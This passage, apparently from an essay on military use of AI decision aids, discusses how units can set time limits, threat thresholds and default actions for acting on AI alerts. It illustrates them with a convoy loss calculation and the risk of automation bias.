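Procedures for challenging a recommendation have the same gap. After the inquiry into the Iraq war, the British Ministry of Defence issued a handbook that encouraged staff to question plans and bring in outside views. Applying that advice to AI recommendations would help prevent rubber-stamping. But a challenge takes time, and it can go on indefinitely if the software provides no way to resolve it and nobody has the authority to end it.

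### Limits, thresholds and default actions

Before an alert arrives, a unit could agree how long to spend on checks, how likely a threat must be before anyone acts, and what to do if time runs out. These suggestions follow from the model of the convoy and have not been tested on security staff using opaque AI.

A time limit should depend on the checks available. Suppose the analyst can first get a second image, which has a 60 per cent chance of settling the matter, then call a nearby unit (30 per cent), and then search old reports (10 per cent). As before, each check halts the convoy, which adds an average loss of 5.4, and the analyst ignores the alert if she remains unsure.

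| Plan | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Ignore the alert at once | 27.0 |
| Get the second image | 16.2 |
| Get the image, then call the unit if still unsure | 15.1 |
| Get the image, call the unit, then search old reports if still unsure | 15.9 |

The best plan is to stop after the call. If each check takes two minutes, the unit should set a four-minute limit, which it can work out long before the convoy leaves. The analyst would find this much harder during the alert, when the old reports might still contain the answer and nobody has told her to stop looking.

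In the alien-medicine game, a time limit made players much faster and only slightly less accurate when they saw the AI's advice immediately, but they also followed more of the bad advice. A time limit may therefore replace some hesitation with automation bias, so a unit should set one only for software it has tested thoroughly.

A threshold agreed in advance also moves some of the responsibility from the analyst to the commander. If the commander has decided that any threat more likely than 29 per cent warrants action, the analyst has to defend only her estimate, not the choice between risking the convoy and harming someone innocent. The threshold has to apply to the probability that the alert is true rather than the score on the screen, and someone must update that probability when the base rate or error rates change.

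The default action, taken if the analyst is still unsure when the time limit expires, should depend on which mistake would do more harm. For a planned strike near civilians, the sensible default is usually to hold fire, because the opportunity may return. For a missile that appears to be a minute away, holding fire could be fatal, but so could firing. The Tornado crew died because Patriot operators had learned to engage early. An adversary who discovered the default could also exploit it, for example by creating ambiguous signals that kept the analyst unsure until time ran out.

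Analysts have a less drastic option than commanders, which is to report a finding as unconfirmed. After six minutes, the analyst with the satellite image could send "possible launcher, automated label, unconfirmed", with the software's error rate on similar images. Her commander would then have some information before the vehicle left. If she sent such a message about every doubtful label, he would soon stop reading them, so the unit would still need a threshold below which she sent nothing. The software could also record whether she chose to send the message or the time limit triggered it, so that her agency could tell a cautious decision from a failure to decide.
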